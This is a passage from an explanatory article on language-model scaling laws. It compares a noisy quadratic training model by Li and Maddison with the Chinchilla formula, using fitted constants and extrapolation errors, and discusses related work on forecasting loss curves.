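The first three terms come from the truncated quadratic described earlier, with P = ½h_1Δ² and Q = γh_1. The variance is the loss that remains after k steps because of gradient noise. In linear regression, the noise would be proportional to the curvature, so r = a, but Li and Maddison let r vary freely. They set d equal to the number of parameters.

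This gives seven constants to fit: L*, P, Q, R, a, b and r. An eighth, the squared length of the initial weights, comes from a correction for layer normalisation. Layer normalisation is standard in transformers and rescales the signals inside the network, so doubling the weights that feed into it leaves the output unchanged. When the weight vector is longer, an update of a given size turns it less, and the gradient is also smaller. Li and Maddison therefore follow a 2017 proposal by van Laarhoven and make the step size inversely proportional to the squared length of the weights, updating it periodically during training.

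The correction matters most for small batches, whose noisy gradients make the weights grow. With large batches, the system predicts well without it. Li and Maddison therefore fit the seven constants to runs with fairly large batches and choose the eighth separately. In the main experiment, they set it to 0.02² per parameter, because 0.02 is a common standard deviation for initial weights.

The sums take little compute to evaluate because the sum over steps is a geometric series and an integral replaces all but the first hundred or so terms of the sum over directions. A complete fit from 1,000 starting points takes less than five minutes.

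### The test

For the main experiment, Li and Maddison trained models similar to the Pythia family, with up to 2 billion parameters, on web text. They used nine compute budgets, each four times the one before, from about 9 × 10^14 to 6 × 10^19 operations. At each budget, they varied the model size and kept the batch near its critical size. They used the four smallest budgets, up to 6 × 10^16 operations, for fitting. In a second group of runs, they varied the batch size for models with 10 million and 100 million parameters.

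A smaller experiment used a different dataset and Llama-style models with up to half a billion parameters. The dataset had too few tokens for a large compute gap, which is the ratio of the largest held-out compute budget to the largest one used for fitting.

The table gives the average errors as Huber losses, in units of 10^(-5). The Huber loss penalises large errors less than squared error does. With the settings used, one unit corresponds to an error of about 1% in the predicted loss.

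| Experiment | Compute gap | Model | Runs used for fitting | Held-out model sizes | Held-out batch sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-style | 1,024 | Chinchilla formula | 0.8 | 9.0 | 9.8 |
| Pythia-style | 1,024 | Noisy Quadratic System | 2.8 | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| Pythia-style | 64 | Chinchilla formula | 1.0 | 5.6 | none |
| Pythia-style | 64 | Noisy Quadratic System | 3.0 | 2.6 | none |
| Llama-style | 6 | Chinchilla formula | 0.7 | 3.7 | 8.7 |
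| Llama-style | 6 | Noisy Quadratic System | 2.5 | 2.9 | 8.2 |

The quadratic is off by nearly 3% on both the small runs used for fitting and the large ones. The Chinchilla formula's error is less than a third of that on the small runs but about 9% on the large ones. The quadratic's extra constants have therefore not led it to overfit, but its error on the small runs shows that it doesn't describe even those accurately. At a loss of 3, an error of nearly 3% is almost 0.1, which is more than the differences between many competing training recipes.

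Li and Maddison also removed the fitting runs with the largest compute budgets, one budget at a time. The Chinchilla formula predicted about as well as the quadratic for compute gaps of up to about 20, but its predictions worsened quickly from 100 onwards. The quadratic remained accurate up to a gap of about 4,000, beyond which only two budgets remained for fitting. The Llama experiment's gap of 6 is within the range where both work, so the differences between them are small there.

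Because the quadratic treats model size, batch size and steps separately, it can also be used to choose their values when time or memory is limited. The values chosen this way were close to the best available, but this test extrapolated compute by a factor of only 1.6.

### Why might exact sums extrapolate better?

Without the variance, the limit of these sums for very large d and k has the same form as the Chinchilla formula. Li and Maddison's fit shows how far real training can be from that limit. For Adam, they found P = 3.6, Q = 0.93, a = 0.59 and b = 0.53, so the size exponent a + b - 1 is 0.12 and ω is 0.20. An example is a model with 100 million parameters after 10,000 steps, again without the variance.

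| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Size term C_1/d^(a+b-1) | 3.3 |
| Steps term C_2/k^ω | 3.7 |
| Sum of the two power laws | 7.0 |
| Excess loss from the exact sums | 3.9 |

The double counting described earlier is severe here because the exponents are so small. Adding L* = 0.45 to the two power laws gives a loss of about 7.5, hardly better than the 8.0 of a model that assigns equal probability to all 3,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

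Fitting the Chinchilla formula to small runs avoids this absurd value by giving other constants, which reproduce how steeply the loss falls with model size and data in those runs. In the exact sums, these slopes change with the stage of training, and the variance depends on batch size, which the Chinchilla formula doesn't include. The formula can therefore fit the small runs very well and still bend the wrong way when extrapolated beyond them.

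This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the quadratic was also fitted to additional runs with varied batch sizes. Adding those runs to the Chinchilla formula's fitting data raised its held-out error from 9.0 to 11.8, because the formula predicts the same loss for two runs that differ only in batch size. The coupled formula of Videau and colleagues would have been a fairer comparison, since it also includes an interaction between model size and data, but Li and Maddison did not test it.

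The learning rate is another possible cause. All the Pythia-style runs started at 0.001, whatever the model size. If that value suited large models less well than small ones, some of the formula's error would come from the training recipe.

### Fitted constants are not measurements

Li and Maddison fitted the system separately to models trained with Adam and models trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, on the same text.

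| Constant | Adam, decaying step size | Gradient descent, constant step size |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| b | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| r | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| L* | 0.45 | 1.12 |

A low value of a resolves one difficulty in matching the quadratic model to language models. If a were near 1, gradient descent could have reached at most about ten million directions in Chinchilla's training run, far fewer than the model's 70 billion parameters. The same limit on the number of steps allows about 150 billion directions when a = 0.59, so every parameter could count as one.

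But when a is below 1, gradient noise should also grow with width, as it does in linear regression. The fitted quadratic avoids this growth only because r is far larger than a, which confines most of the noise to the steepest directions. In this respect, it differs from the linear regression that theorists use to derive scaling laws.

Other constants are hard to take literally. L* differs by 0.67 between the two optimisers, though the training text was the same. With the Adam constants, the loss before any training would be about 33, four times the loss from guessing uniformly among tokens, and would take roughly 300 steps to fall to a realistic level. So P and b are values chosen to fit the later losses, and they do not describe the errors of an actual untrained network. Nobody has yet measured a spectrum in a small language model and used it to predict a large model's loss without fitting.

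Changing the initial learning rate also affects the system's predictions more than it affects the losses of real models, so the system cannot yet be used to choose a learning rate. The language modelling in the test was unusually simple, with a vocabulary of 3,000 tokens and sequences of 128 tokens. Developers normally use vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens and much longer sequences.

### Other extrapolation contests

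Forecasting over a thousandfold range is hard with any formula. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) points out that uncertainty in an exponent widens the forecast in proportion to the logarithm of the range. For instance, an error of 0.01 in the exponent on compute changes the predicted excess loss by about 7% over a factor of 1,000.

Videau and colleagues fitted several formulas to Farseer runs that used less compute, then tested them on the 112 runs that used the most. The table gives the average percentage error, grouped by the number of tokens per parameter.

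| Formula | 1.8 to 7 | 10 to 40 | 56 to 158 | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 1.52 | 3.47 | 1.94 | 2.34 |
| Coupled, six constants | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Nine constants | 0.46 | 1.20 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Separate power law for each ratio | 1.32 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.99 |

The Chinchilla formula does worst in the middle column, the range that includes the usually recommended 20 tokens per parameter. Yet it explains 99.5% of the variation among held-out runs inside the fitted range, so a close fit inside that range is weak evidence of accurate extrapolation.

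These alternatives do not simulate training, and neither does the formula that did best in a comparison on the original Chinchilla runs. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted formulas to runs with up to 4 billion parameters and used them to predict the losses of larger ones. The Chinchilla power-law formula was off by 1.34% on average, and a quadratic polynomial in the logarithms of model size and data was off by 0.79%. The polynomial is unrelated to a quadratic training loss, so beating the Chinchilla formula is weak evidence that a model has the right mechanism.

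Fitted scaling laws do sometimes hold at long range. In *Predict before you train* (2026), physicists fitted a scaling law to models of particle collisions and predicted five later runs, with up to 113 times more compute, to within 0.7%. They had tried several learning rates for each combination of model size and budget and kept the best run. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) also reports that, with rigorous tuning, scaling laws hold for models as small as a few million parameters, though it advises care in extrapolating them. Both results give more reason to suspect that the fixed learning rate made the Chinchilla formula do worse in Li and Maddison's test.

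A formula can also predict the loss well without predicting the best model size well. In *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of methods for analysing scaling experiments, the Chinchilla formula extrapolated losses better than a plain power law in compute, but this advantage did not extend to predicting the optimal size. That depended more on whether the small runs showed the best size at each compute budget.

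### Loss curves with a common shape

A quadratic can predict the shape of loss curves as well as final losses. Qiu and colleagues found that the loss curves of compute-optimal models coincide after rescaling, and the truncated quadratic produces the same collapse if every run ends at the same τ. This argument applies to exact gradients. With sampled gradients and a changing step size, noise could alter the curves of small and large models differently.

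Qiu and colleagues worked out this deformation using a quadratic, in which gradient noise raises the loss by about ¼γV. Here γ is the current step size and V is the variance of the gradient noise, summed over all directions. They took the loss curve of a transformer trained at a constant step size and measured V in runs with other schedules. They then predicted the loss curves of those runs by changing only the noise term, comparing runs at equal intrinsic time.

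A single coefficient of 0.21 in place of ¼ matched the curves for all the schedules, model sizes and training lengths tested on small images. For simpler networks on a regression task, the best coefficient was 0.26. This approach is more closely tied to theory than fitting seven constants, because V is measured and the coefficient has a predicted value. But the agreement is partly luck, because the full calculation has another term for the change in V between schedules, and including it sometimes made the predictions worse.

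The curves still collapse because the ratio of V to the excess loss depended on the fraction of training completed but not on model size, so every curve is stretched by the same factor at the same stage. Linear regression predicts this only if the labels contain no random errors. Otherwise V should follow the total loss, including the irreducible error, and the ratio should rise with model size because larger models have less excess loss. Language has a large irreducible error, and Qiu and colleagues do not explain why the ratio stayed the same across model sizes.

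Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, found the same regularity at practical scale in their Celerity language models, which have 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters. The curves coincided when all models had the same number of tokens per parameter, the same step-size schedule and the same averaging time, which is the fraction of a run over which AdamW effectively averages its updates. The curves for the Llama 2 models, which differ in tokens per parameter and averaging time, did not coincide. In one Celerity run, a departure from the common curve revealed a numerical fault well before the loss visibly rose.

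Bergsma and colleagues use a noisy quadratic with only one direction to explain the role of the averaging time. Its loss decays exponentially to a noise floor, so it is not the source of the power laws in their account. They got the best alignment by dividing each curve by its final loss without subtracting any irreducible error, but in a power-law quadratic with L* above zero, only the excess loss should collapse exactly.

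The collapse makes it possible to forecast a whole training run. Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, fitted the common curve and a scaling law for the final loss to models with 1.18 to 4.16 billion parameters. With these fits, they predicted the loss curve of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5% after the first few hundred steps. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, the larger model uses only about three times as much compute as the largest one they fitted. They also found that the loss at any fraction of training follows a power law in compute with the same exponent as the final loss. The truncated quadratic implies this too, because its excess loss is the product of one factor that depends on compute and another that depends on the stage of training.

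Bu and colleagues derive their formula for the common curve from general convex optimisation, not from a power-law spectrum. The formula adds a constant, a learning term that falls as the inverse of the summed step sizes, and a noise term proportional to the current step size. A power-law quadratic has a similar noise term, but its learning term falls as the summed step sizes to the power -ω. Because Bu and colleagues fit both the constant and an offset to the sum, the two learning terms can look much alike over a single run. Their forecast is therefore good evidence for the collapse and the noise term, but gives little evidence about the spectrum.
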